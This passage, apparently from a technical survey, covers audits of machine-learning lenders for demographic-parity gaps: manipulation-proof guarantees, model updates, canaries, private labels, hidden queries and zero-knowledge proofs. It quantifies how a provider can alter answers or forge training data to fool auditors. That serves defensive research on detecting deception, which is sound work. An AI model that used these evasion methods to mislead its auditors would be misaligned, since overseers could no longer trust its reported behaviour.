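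Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst subgroup is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning. Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as combinations of attributes or linear thresholds, so no fast algorithm is likely to find the worst subgroup every time. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* cites a 2024 hardness result for Gaussian features and subgroups defined by linear boundaries through the origin, which suggests that the problem can be hard even when the data is well-behaved.

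The equivalence also means that auditors can use ordinary learning methods, such as logistic regression or boosting, which often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfair subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can confirm a gap found this way with a fresh sample of the subgroup's members, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out an unfair subgroup.

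### Checking a claim with the provider's help

A provider can reduce the number of queries an audit needs by sharing its model. Suppose the lender gives the auditor a complete copy. The auditor computes the gap on the copy, then compares the copy's decisions with the lender's answers on random people. If the groups are equally large and the tolerance is 0.05, the copy and the lender's model may disagree on at most 2.5% of people. By the formula for rare failures, 120 matching answers establish this with 95% confidence, whereas estimating the gap by random sampling takes 2,952 queries. The number of matching answers needed doesn't grow with the model's complexity, but the lender has to reveal its model to the auditor.

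This simple check doesn't work for a claim about every alternative model, such as a lender's claim that no model in its class would make fewer errors. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised such problems in 2021 as PAC verification, which *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops further. In PAC verification, a powerful but untrusted prover helps a verifier with little data find a model close to the best in a class. The verifier should get such a model if the prover is honest, and can reject the prover's help, so that it should have only a small probability of accepting a bad model if the prover cheats.

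The aim is for the verifier to use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn the model alone. According to Yan and Zhang, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for some hypothesis classes, while for others verification takes as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* adds protocols for several classes of yes/no functions. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to the problem of testing whether any model in the class can distinguish the data from a known distribution. Help is therefore most useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check against a small sample.

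The auditor's own data must be trustworthy. The auditor can check a claim about error rates against repayment records from a source the lender doesn't control. But the answers needed to check a claim about the lender's decisions usually come from the lender, which could alter them to match a false copy of its model.

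## Flexible models and model updates as limits on audit guarantees

An audit can give a useful manipulation-proof estimate only if the answers restrict what the lender's model can predict for people outside the audit set. A few hundred answers tightly restrict these predictions for a linear model trained on thousands of records, but they may barely restrict them for a large ensemble of decision trees.

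### When choosing queries cannot help

Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a provider's models can produce any pattern of decisions, no audit strategy gives a stronger manipulation-proof guarantee than random sampling.

Suppose there are 5,000 people in each group and the auditor queries 250 from each. A replacement model has to repeat those 500 decisions but can treat the other 9,500 people in any way. The gap most in favour of group A comes from approving all 4,750 unqueried members of A and refusing all 4,750 unqueried members of B. The gap most in favour of B comes from doing the reverse. Between these two models, each group's approval rate changes by 4,750/5,000, or 0.95, in opposite directions. The μ-diameter is therefore 1.9, compared with 2 before the audit. In general,

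μ-diameter = 2 − (share of A queried) − (share of B queried)

As in the earlier example with a million applicants, neither the answers nor the auditor's choice of people affects the diameter. For any strategy, a random sample that takes as many people from each group as the strategy does leaves the same diameter, which proves the result.

If the lender approved half of each sample, its gap after a switch could be anywhere from −0.95 to 0.95. For a manipulation-proof estimate with a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would have to query 9,500 of the 10,000 people.

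An auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class is in the same position, because any pattern of decisions is then possible. Knowing the class is necessary for a better guarantee but not sufficient.

How the auditor splits queries between groups still matters. If A has 700 members and B has 9,300, a query in A reduces the diameter by 1/700 and a query in B by only 1/9,300. Sampling 500 people in proportion to group size leaves a diameter of 1.9, while spending all 500 queries on A leaves about 1.29. But an auditor who queries only A learns nothing about B's approval rate and so can't estimate the current gap.

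### Models with limited memory

To study classes that are flexible but not unlimited, Godinot and colleagues analysed a model that works like a list. It stores decisions for m people and refuses everyone else. If the audit finds k approvals, the lender has m − k places left on the list. A replacement model can use them all to approve members of A, or all to approve members of B, so

μ-diameter = min(unqueried in A, m − k)/(size of A) + min(unqueried in B, m − k)/(size of B)

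Suppose a population has 300 people in A and 700 in B, and a lender uses all of its 50 places for approvals. If an auditor happened to query exactly those 50 people, no places would be left free and the diameter would be zero. A random sample of 100 people would find about five approvals and leave a diameter of 0.21. The diameter therefore depends heavily on whom the auditor queries, but the auditor doesn't know in advance whom the lender approves.

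With 800 places, it no longer matters who gets approved, because even after 100 approvals the lender has enough places left for everyone in either group. The formula then reduces to the one for unlimited models. In a simulation with this population and 100 queries, the best audit set was no better than a random one once the list could hold more than 70% of the population. The simulation seems to have held the split between groups fixed. With 800 places, the formula still depends on that split, giving 1.8 for a proportional sample and 1.67 for an audit of group A alone.

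### Models that fit most patterns

Few real models can reproduce every possible pattern of decisions on 10,000 people. Many can memorise their training data and still predict well on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. Godinot and colleagues extended their result to such models. They assumed that the class can match any answers on the audit set while sorting everyone else by group, in either direction, with an error rate of e. For groups of equal size, this gives

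μ-diameter ≥ (2 − share of A queried − share of B queried) × (1 − 2e)

With 250 queries per group and an error rate of 5%, the model makes 475 mistakes among the 9,500 unqueried people. Each mistake shrinks the gap by 1/5,000, so both extremes move inwards by 0.095 and the diameter is at least 1.71. Choosing the 250 people in each group more cleverly could therefore reduce the diameter by at most 0.19.

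The inequality printed in the paper is weaker than this one. For groups of equal size, its right-hand side is never positive, so it is uninformative. Repeating the proof for that case gives the formula above.

The assumption that the model can sort people by group is a strong one, because it holds only if group membership can be predicted from the model's inputs. If it can't, e is about 50% and the bound falls to zero.

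### Capacity and manipulability in trained models

Godinot and colleagues then used Rademacher complexity to measure how flexible ordinary models are. They give each person in a sample a random label of +1 or −1 and find the model in the class that best matches the labels. They then multiply each person's label by the model's prediction (also +1 or −1) and average the results over the sample to get a score. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over many random labellings. It ranges from 0 for a class containing a single model to 1 for a class that can fit any labels.

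Two applicants can be labelled in four equally likely ways. An income cut-off can fit three of these labellings perfectly, for a score of 1 each. The fourth approves the poorer applicant and refuses the richer one, and a cut-off can get at most one of the two right, for a score of 0. The complexity is the average of the four scores, 0.75. Complexity falls as the sample grows, so the researchers averaged it over several sample sizes and called the result the model's capacity.

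They compared capacity with manipulability, which they defined as the average μ-diameter after a random audit. Their experiments covered 500 combinations of settings across linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. They treated each combination as a separate hypothesis class and audited a random 10% of each dataset.

| Dataset | Records | Queries | Highest capacity reached | Manipulability of the most flexible models |
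|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student Performance | 395 | about 40 | 1 | near the maximum |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | about 617 | no more than 0.2 | well below the maximum |
| Adult Income | 22,268 | about 2,227 | 1 | near the maximum |

The formula for unlimited models gives a maximum of 1.8 here. Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. COMPAS may be an exception because many defendants have identical values for the few features used, and a model has to treat identical inputs alike.

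For models of intermediate capacity, the diameter varied considerably between random audit sets, so choosing queries well could still help.

The settings with the most accurate predictions had low manipulability on COMPAS and Adult Income. An honest lender that tunes for accuracy would probably choose a model class that is easy to audit, but the auditor can rely on this only if the lender keeps to the declared settings.

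A lender could also choose a manipulable model class from the start. Within each family, the researchers compared the test accuracy of the most manipulable settings with that of the most accurate ones. The loss was below 1 percentage point in every case except decision trees and linear models on Student Performance. This small loss is no cause for concern for linear models on the larger datasets, because even their most manipulable settings leave little room for manipulation. Boosted trees are more worrying because they have high capacity and lose little accuracy.

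This comparison measures only the accuracy a lender loses by keeping the option to manipulate. A lender whose model went on to approve nearly everyone in A and nobody in B would lose far more than 1 point of accuracy. The guarantee has to cover that model because it fits the answers, even though no lender would profit from it. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access, or should require certificates that are easy to verify.

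### How far a provider can widen the gap

The μ-diameter compares the two most extreme models. Verma and colleagues instead asked how much a provider that can use any model can widen its current gap after an audit with B queries.

Suppose the lender currently favours group A or treats the groups equally. To widen the gap in A's favour, it can approve members of A whom it now refuses, or refuse members of B whom it now approves. Let N be the number of people in these two categories. The auditor can query at most B of them, so the lender remains free to change at least N − B decisions. Each change moves one group's approval rate by one over the size of that group, which is at least 1/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. Hence

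increase in the gap ≥ (N − B)/s_max

With 5,000 people in each group and a lender that approves half of each, N is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. After an audit with 500 queries, the lender can raise its gap from zero to at least 4,500/5,000 = 0.9.

The calculation favours the auditor by assuming that every query goes to someone whose decision the lender would otherwise change. The lender can do better than the bound here by favouring B instead, although Verma and colleagues call the bound exact for groups of equal size. An audit aimed only at refused members of A and approved members of B would do nothing to prevent that. The auditor's best defence is to use half the queries against each possibility, but the lender can still reach a gap of 0.95 in either direction. A random sample of 250 people from each group does the same on average, so even an auditor who knew all the lender's decisions in advance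 could hardly improve on random sampling.

Starting with a fair model doesn't restrict the lender. For groups of equal size, N/s_max equals 1 minus the current gap, so a smaller gap leaves more room to widen it. A lender that starts with a gap of 0.3 has an N of 3,500 and can add at least 0.6, which brings the gap to the same 0.9.

### When the audit set must also be representative

An audit set chosen only to block changes misrepresents the lender. If it contained only refused members of A and approved members of B, the approval rates in the set would be 0% for A and 100% for B, even if the lender treated the groups equally. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider audits in which the gap on the audit set must be within α of the lender's true gap.

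Take the lender with no gap, let α be 0.05, and suppose the auditor queries 250 people from each group. If the approval rates on the audit set are r_A and r_B, the number of queries that block a change in A's favour is

250 × (1 − r_A) + 250 × r_B = 250 × (1 + r_B − r_A)

The requirement keeps r_B − r_A at or below 0.05, so at most 262 of the 500 queries block a change the lender would want to make. The lender can then widen its gap by at least 0.95 instead of 0.9. Most of the other queries go to people whose decisions the lender had no reason to change, but the audit needs them for an accurate estimate.

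For audit sets without a fixed split, the paper's bound adds a term to (N − B)/s_max. With groups of equal size, this term simplifies to the refusal rate of the less favoured group. In this example the term would be 0.5, and the bound would allow the lender to widen its gap by 1.4, which is impossible because the gap can't exceed 1. The formula applies only if the budget is large enough, here at least 2,632 queries.

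Verma and colleagues measured increases much smaller than their bounds. The bounds let the lender use any model, while the experiments restricted it to logistic regression or a small neural network. Their approximate search may also have missed the most biased models. In the experiments, lenders that began with a more biased model generally ended with a larger gap, whereas the bounds give nearly the same final gap regardless of the starting gap.

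### Updates that change answers but not the gap

Requiring unchanged answers can also be too strict. Lenders retrain their models when new data arrives or the economy changes, and an ordinary update may alter some decisions on the audit set without making the model less fair.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing*, modified Yan and Zhang's algorithm to tolerate up to r changed answers. They tested it on COMPAS with diameters that allowed for five changes. For linear classifiers, the modification did not help, and beyond 200 queries all methods, including random sampling, performed equally well. For decision trees, it reached a diameter of 0.25 with up to 400 fewer queries, a reduction of about two thirds. Yan and Zhang's original algorithm did no better than random sampling on the trees, although it had performed best in their own experiments with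 smaller query budgets and linear models.

Counting changed answers is still a crude test, because an update can alter many decisions without changing the gap. Ajarra and Basu (2026) drop the requirement in *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* and a longer version, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*. The lender discloses a class of models it might use in future. The auditor estimates the current model's gap from a random sample of its decisions, then identifies the models in the disclosed class that have the same gap to within a tolerance. They call these models the prospect class. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the lender uses now.

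The ten loan applicants show how the two approaches differ. The lender's cut-off is at applicant 7, its gap is 0.4, and it discloses that it will keep using an income cut-off.

| Cut-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The prospect class consists of the cut-offs at 3, 5, 7 and 9. After the earlier audit of applicants 5, 8 and 7, the rule that audited answers must not change would forbid a move to any of the other three cut-offs. It would still allow the move to 6, where the gap is 0.6.

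An update can do harm even if it keeps the gap the same. If the lender moves its cut-off to 9, it refuses everyone in group B, and the gap stays at 0.4 only because it also refuses one more member of A.

The paper distinguishes two tasks. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the disclosed class whose gap is as close to the current one as the class allows. Naming the cut-off at 9 would be enough. In strong auditing, the auditor has to find all such models and no others.

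The paper's definition of strong auditing is too demanding, even for a short list of models. If a model's gap is very close to the edge of the tolerance, no sample of reasonable size can show whether it is within the tolerance. A workable definition would let the auditor leave such models undecided, as property testers do.

The paper also suggests that the lender could deploy a majority vote among the models in the prospect class, but the vote can have a different gap from the individual models. Suppose P and Q belong to group A, and R and S to group B. One model approves P and R, another approves P and S, and a third approves nobody. All three have a gap of zero, but a majority vote approves only P, for a gap of 0.5.

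### The SP dimension

Ajarra and Basu wanted a measure of how hard a disclosed class is to audit for demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. They start, as the VC dimension does, from a set of people whom the class can label in every possible way. They then count fewer patterns, on the grounds that some amount to the same treatment of the two groups. If a of these people are in one group and b in the other, the count is

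2^(a+b) + (a + b) − 2^a − 2^b

The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count. For straight boundaries in two dimensions, the VC dimension is 3. With one person in one group and two in the other, the count is 8 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 5, and the SP dimension is about 2.3. The eight patterns can produce five different gaps, which matches the count.

For larger sets, the formula removes few patterns. Five people in each group have 1,024 possible patterns, and the formula keeps 970 of them, although only 11 different gaps are possible. The SP dimension is then 9.92 instead of 10. By this formula, it is never more than 1 below the VC dimension, so the two measures are interchangeable in practice. According to the paper, the sample sizes are the same up to constant factors.

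The paper's upper bound on the sample size is also very large. For straight boundaries in two dimensions, with ε and δ both at 0.05 and groups of equal size, the bound is about 2.5 million labelled people even if its hidden constant is 1. Random sampling estimates the current gap with 2,952 queries.

The auditor does not need most of those labels, because it can compute the disclosed models' gaps from applicant records without querying the lender. A more complex class may therefore require more records but not more queries.

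### Disclosed classes without a finite dimension

Ajarra and Basu conclude that neither weak nor strong auditing is possible if a class has infinite VC dimension. This seems too pessimistic for weak auditing. Suppose the disclosed class contains every possible rule and the current gap is 0.4. The auditor can propose a rule that refuses everyone in B and approves the 40% of A with the highest incomes. This rule belongs to the class and has a gap of 0.4, and the auditor needs only an ordinary sample of incomes to find the cut-off.

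The argument for the negative result relies on a lower bound of order SP/ε² on the number of samples, where SP is the SP dimension. The proof assumes that every disagreement between two models adds to the difference between their gaps. But disagreements can cancel, as they did for the copy with its cut-off at applicant 5, which had the correct gap despite two wrong decisions.

Strong auditing is difficult even when the VC dimension is small. A lender can shift a straight boundary slightly in infinitely many ways without changing any decision, so the auditor can't list every matching model. Ajarra and Basu propose estimating the prospect ratio instead, the share of the disclosed class that preserves the gap. The auditor draws models at random from the class and counts how many match. For the income cut-offs, the ratio is 4 out of 11. In an infinite class, the ratio depends on how the auditor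 draws the models, and Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that this choice is largely arbitrary.

In the experiments, the current model was a logistic regression trained on COMPAS and Student Performance, and its possible replacement was a neural network or a random forest. The researchers drew a fixed number of candidate replacements and tried to identify those with the same gap. In two of the tests, estimates from 200 labelled people were close to the true prospect ratios of 0.075 and 0.125. With 1,000 people, the estimates were off by at most 0.005.

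A correct ratio doesn't show that the auditor found the right models. Among the income cut-offs, an auditor who chose 2, 4, 8 and 10 would also report 4 out of 11, even though all four have a gap of 0.2. The researchers therefore measured errors in the gap too. According to the text, these errors stayed below the tolerance of 0.005, but the summary table lists 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on Student Performance with 1,000 labelled people. An error of 0.023 would be small enough for many audits, but not for a claim that an update preserves the gap to within 0.005.

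### What the lender has to be honest about

An auditor must trust the lender more when the lender can update its model than when the model's answers are fixed. The lender supplies the labelled sample, so the auditor must trust that the sample is random and that the labels are the current model's real decisions. The auditor must also trust the lender to disclose the class of models its next one will come from, then to deploy a model from the subset the auditor approved.

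None of the guarantees in this section covers false answers during the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* and the 2026 protocol by Godinot and colleagues address that problem with private labels and hidden queries.

If updates are allowed to change individual decisions, the auditor also can't check the lender by resubmitting the audit set, because a different answer could come from a permitted update. To check whether the gap has changed, the auditor must draw a new random sample after each update, which takes another 2,952 queries for a tolerance of 0.05.

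## Detecting answers altered for the auditor

A provider can also cheat during the audit by sending the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. Resubmitting the audit set later won't expose the fraud, because the provider can store its false answers and repeat them.

### Volkswagen and Meta

Volkswagen cheated in this way with its diesel cars, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges over about 590,000 vehicles. The cars' software recognised the standard driving cycles that regulators had published for emissions tests, as the U.S. Department of Justice described in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The software kept emissions within the legal limit during a test but cut back the emission controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. It also used steering wheel position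 and air pressure to recognise a test, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one car exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Even then, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving regulators innocent technical explanations. A later settlement required the company to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

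Meta's treatment of scam advertisements in Japan is a less clear-cut case. Reuters reported on it in December 2025, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads, to see how many scams they could find. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most there, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Internal documents quoted in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Staff reported finding no fraudulent-looking ads in the last four days of the effort.

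Meta replied that removing scam ads was not misleading, and that it had deleted them from its platforms as well as from the library. The search results were therefore accurate, but they were a poor guide to the scams other searches would have found, because Meta had concentrated on removing the ads regulators were likely to see.

Both companies could predict what the inspectors would look at. If an auditor tests a lender's model by sending a list of applicants to decide on, the lender has the same advantage.

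### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose the lender's gap on the audit set is 0.11 and the permitted gap is 0.10. The audit set contains 200 people from each group, so changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. The lender can hide the excess of 0.01 by changing two of its 400 answers.

In general, as Godinot and colleagues showed in their 2026 paper,

altered answers needed ≥ (gap to hide) × (size of the smaller group in the audit set)

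rounded up to a whole number. The gap to hide is the part above the permitted level. The smaller group matters because each of its members has the most influence on the gap. In a balanced audit set of 400, hiding a gap of 0.10 takes 20 changes. If the smaller group has only 40 members, it takes four.

Random sampling doesn't protect against altered answers, because the lender sees the applicants before it answers. Sending them one at a time makes lying harder, since the lender has to decide whether to lie about each one without knowing who comes next. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider receives every query at once and knows that they all come from the audit.

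The formula also lets the lender override any answer individually. A lender that could change its answers only by training another model of the same type might have to change more of them.

### Canaries

An auditor can catch altered answers by including some queries whose true answers it already knows, called canaries. For example, it could submit a few applications through the lender's public website, record the decisions, and later put the same applications in the audit set. If a decision has changed, the lender has either updated its model or lied.

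Let k be the number of canaries, n the size of the audit set and m the number of altered answers. Let q be the probability that a canary looks like any other query to the provider, which would otherwise take care to answer it truthfully. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of detection as

1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

In the balanced audit of 400 people, hiding a gap of 0.10 requires changing 20 answers. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor detects the fraud with probability 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The auditor needs 74 canaries to raise this probability to 95%.

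Auditing more people doesn't reduce the number of canaries needed to detect altered answers. If the lender makes as few changes as possible, the share of answers it alters, m/n, equals the gap to hide times the smaller group's share of the audit set, regardless of the set's size. A 95% chance of detection therefore takes about 3/(q × gap to hide × smaller group's share) canaries. If the smaller group is 7% of the audit set, as in the census example, detecting a hidden gap of 0.10 takes 534 canaries, compared with 74 when the groups are the same size. An auditor who can choose the people in the audit set should therefore take equal numbers from each group.

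Finding canaries is harder than it looks from the formula. Godinot and colleagues suggest using labels from crowd workers, but these give the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. Their credit-default model was about 82% accurate, so an honest lender using it would contradict at least one of five correctly labelled canaries 63% of the time. Collecting the model's answers through the public interface avoids this problem, but the lender may notice that the same application has arrived twice, which lowers q.

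### Private labelled data

Correct labels can still be useful if the auditor allows for honest mistakes. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor with labelled data, such as records of who repaid a loan. A lender with a good model should approve most of the people who repaid. The auditor therefore checks both that the gap is within the permitted level and that the share of answers contradicting the records is below a threshold.

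The records are useless if the lender knows them. To prove this, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that at least one set of answers passes both tests. (If none did, the auditor could conclude that the lender was unfair without asking it anything.) A lender that knows the records and the threshold can work out which sets of answers pass and send one of them, whatever its real model is.

Suppose the records show that, of the ten loan applicants in the first example, applicants 7 to 10 would repay and the others would not. The lender approves only those four, which gives it a gap of 0.4. If the auditor permits no gap but allows two contradictions with the records, the lender can claim that it refuses applicant 7 and approves applicant 5. It then appears to approve two people from each group and passes both tests.

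This rules out public benchmark data as a safeguard, as well as assumptions the provider supplied, such as a declared hypothesis class.

If the records are private, the lender's best plan is to remove the gap by changing as few of its real answers as possible, and hope the result still looks accurate enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues represented the audit geometrically to calculate how often this fails.

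Treat the n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. The answers that pass the accuracy test form a ball centred on the records, and the answers with no gap form a flat surface. The lender moves from its real answers to the nearest point on that surface. The auditor catches it if this point is outside the ball. Let r be the distance from the records to the surface, divided by the radius of the ball. If the lender's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the probability of detection is

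1 − (1/W) × (∫ sinⁿθ dθ from 0 to arccos r + r·(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2))

where W is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The part subtracted from 1 is the share of the ball from which the lender can reach the surface without leaving the ball.

The theorem as printed has a minus sign before the last term, but the volumes in its proof add up to the formula given here. For r = 0.5 and n = 2, the printed formula gives a detection probability of 116%. The corrected probability is 6%, and it rises to 56% for n = 10. The paper also derives a lower bound from the printed formula, so the bound is wrong too. For r = 0.5 and n = 2, it is 55%, although the true probability is 6%.

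If the records show no gap, r is 0 and the formula implies that the auditor never catches the lender, because removing the gap always brings the answers closer to the records. If r is 1, the auditor always catches the lender. Private records are therefore most useful where people's true outcomes differ between the groups, which is also where an honest and accurate lender would have a gap.

For r = 0.5, the formula predicts almost certain detection with 100 records, but this is too optimistic. The formula assumes that the lender's real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 5% of its radius, so this in effect assumes that the lender's model barely passes the accuracy test. A lender with a more accurate model can alter its answers more and still pass.

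### How much a provider could hide

The experiments were much less encouraging for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a small image network on celebrity photographs and measured gaps between men and women in predictions such as whether the person was smiling. They also trained logistic regression and boosted trees to predict employment from Minnesota census records, and compared the predictions for white people with those for everyone else.

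The false answers came from four existing methods for making models fairer. A company would normally apply such a method to the model that serves its customers, but here the provider applied it only to the answers it sent to the auditor. The provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, and nearly all of the methods could conceal the original gap completely.

The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled records and set the accuracy threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained for the task. This threshold is strict because an honest provider with a slightly worse model would exceed it on a large enough sample. In the smile-recognition task, the gap that the provider could hide fell to zero as the number of records grew. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some of the gap at every sample size tested.

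The difference comes from how predictable the outcome is. Good models usually give the same answer about whether someone is smiling, so a few false answers stand out. Employment is harder to predict from census data, so even unaltered answers contain many mistakes, which makes false ones harder to detect. A provider can also choose to lie about borderline people, for whom either answer is about equally likely to match the records. Loan repayment is hard to predict too, so an auditor of a lender should probably expect that some manipulation could go undetected in a check against the records.

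### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

A provider can aim its lies precisely only if it knows the audit set. The hidden-query protocol of Godinot and colleagues, mentioned earlier, takes this knowledge away:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large pool of people who represent the population.
2. The provider runs its model on everyone in the pool and stores the answers.
3. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the pool and reads only those answers, using private information retrieval.
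4. The auditor computes the gap on the audit set and compares it with the permitted level.

The retrieval step uses encryption to hide which answer the auditor wants. Suppose the auditor wants the third of five answers. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 separately and sends them to the lender. The encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the lender can multiply each one by the corresponding answer and add up the results. The sum is the third answer, still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

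In the version Godinot and colleagues used, the lender also sends a digest of the stored answers before the audit, so it can't change them partway through. Reading one entry took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes/no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB one. These times exclude the preparation and running the model on the whole pool. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

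The lender now has to reduce the gap in the whole pool, and by more than the excess, because the gap in a random audit set may be larger than the gap in the pool. According to the paper's main theorem, the lender passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

(gap to hide + √(2·ln(4/δ)/s)) × (size of the smaller group in the pool)

answers, where s is the size of the smaller group in the audit set.

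Suppose the gap to hide is 0.10, the audit set has 400 entries and the pool has 2,000, both with equal groups, and δ is 0.05. The square root is then 0.209, so the lender must alter 0.309 × 1,000 answers, or 310 after rounding up. That is 15.5% of the pool, compared with 5% of the audit set in an ordinary audit. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the probability of detection rises from about 18% to about 48%.

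However, the theorem shows how many changes are enough for the lender to pass. It doesn't prove that the lender needs that many, although the paper's introduction describes the result as forcing the provider to make more changes. The table shows what happens if the lender makes fewer changes. Its third row uses the normal approximation and assumes approval rates near 50%, where chance affects the gap most.

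| Audit and the lender's aim | Altered answers | Share altered | Detection with 5 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 20 of 400 | 5% | 18% |
| Hidden queries, even chance of passing | 100 of 2,000 | 5% | 18% |
| Hidden queries, about 95% chance of passing | 175 of 2,000 | 8.8% | 30% |
| Hidden queries, number from the theorem | 310 of 2,000 | 15.5% | 48% |

A larger pool makes lies easier to detect only because the lender has to leave a margin for chance. The size alone doesn't help, because the numbers of altered and truthful answers grow in the same proportion, so a canary is no more likely to land on an altered one. A lender that accepts a one-in-two risk of failing the fairness test leaves no margin, and canaries catch it no more often than in an ordinary audit.

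The lender also can't reach the theorem's number if the permitted gap is below 0.209, because it can't reduce the pool's gap below zero. If the permitted gap is 0.05 and approval rates are near 50%, even an honest lender with no gap in the pool would fail about a quarter of the time, because the 400 people are chosen at random. To avoid this, an auditor has to read more answers or allow for sampling error, and both make the lender's margin smaller.

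### Results on credit, criminal-justice and hate-speech data

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of their protocol for models trained on three datasets. Each audit set was half the size of the pool. The permitted gap was half of the model's true gap, so the provider had to hide the other half. Under the protocol, the provider aimed to pass with 80% probability. The table gives the results with 50 canaries.

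| Dataset and groups | True gap | Smaller group's share | Changes, ordinary | Changes, hidden | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, gender | 0.028 | 39.6% | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit default, education | 0.044 | 17.9% | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit default, marriage | 0.009 | 45.5% | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit default, age | 0.027 | 36.7% | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
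| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19.0% | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34.1% | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8.3% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the queries raised the chance of detection by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. The design of the comparison explains this improvement, which the paper describes as often roughly a factor of two. In all seven rows, the permitted gap is smaller than the theorem's margin, so no number of changes can reach the theorem's target. The researchers instead counted the changes needed to remove the pool's gap completely. The provider hides only half of its gap in the ordinary audit, so it alters twice as large a share of its answers in the hidden audit, and a canary is twice as likely to hit one of them. A real provider might stop earlier and accept a greater risk of failing the audit.

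The protocol performed poorly on HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. The provider could remove the whole gap by altering 26 of 36,450 answers, which 50 canaries would detect less than 3% of the time. Reaching 95% would take more than 5,000 canaries. Part of the reason is that the gap was only 0.8 percentage points, which few regulators would worry about. The small size of the group also matters. If the gap had been as large as the racial gap on COMPAS, the detection rate would have been about 42%, compared with 90% on COMPAS itself.

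Godinot and colleagues recommend using a large pool with enough members of every group and sampling equally from each group. They also suggest asking the provider to label the smaller group first. If the provider answered truthfully for that group, it would then have to alter answers for the larger group, where hiding the same gap takes more changes. But the order of the requests could reveal information about the audit, so this version would need its own analysis.

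The pool remains visible to the provider, which can label it with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. An auditor using hidden queries can't detect this without canaries or other outside evidence. Running the model on encrypted applications would remove the need for a pool, but current methods are slow and often require changes to the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Canaries catch altered answers only some of the time. With cryptographic proofs, a provider would have to break the cryptography to pass off false answers as the model's own. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, which reveals nothing about the model but prevents the provider from substituting another one later. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets a fairness requirement. The proof convinces the auditor that this is true without revealing anything else about the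 model.

Researchers have built several systems of this kind. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) handles fully connected neural networks. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) covers any model that produces a score, because the provider can adjust the approval thresholds until the decisions meet the requirement on a committed dataset, and then prove that they do. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a measure of fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, which avoids the slow step of proving each decision separately. It took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters, less than half as many as the BERT networks used as surrogates in the language-model audits.

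A valid proof can still give a false impression of the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues pointed out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that many of these proofs cover only the audit data. A provider that sees this data before committing to a model can construct training data that makes the model behave well on the audit data and badly elsewhere. In one attack, a model passed a test requiring 99% accuracy on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on new samples from the same population. The provider trained the model honestly on the forged data, so a proof of correct training would not have exposed the attack. Statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't detect it either.

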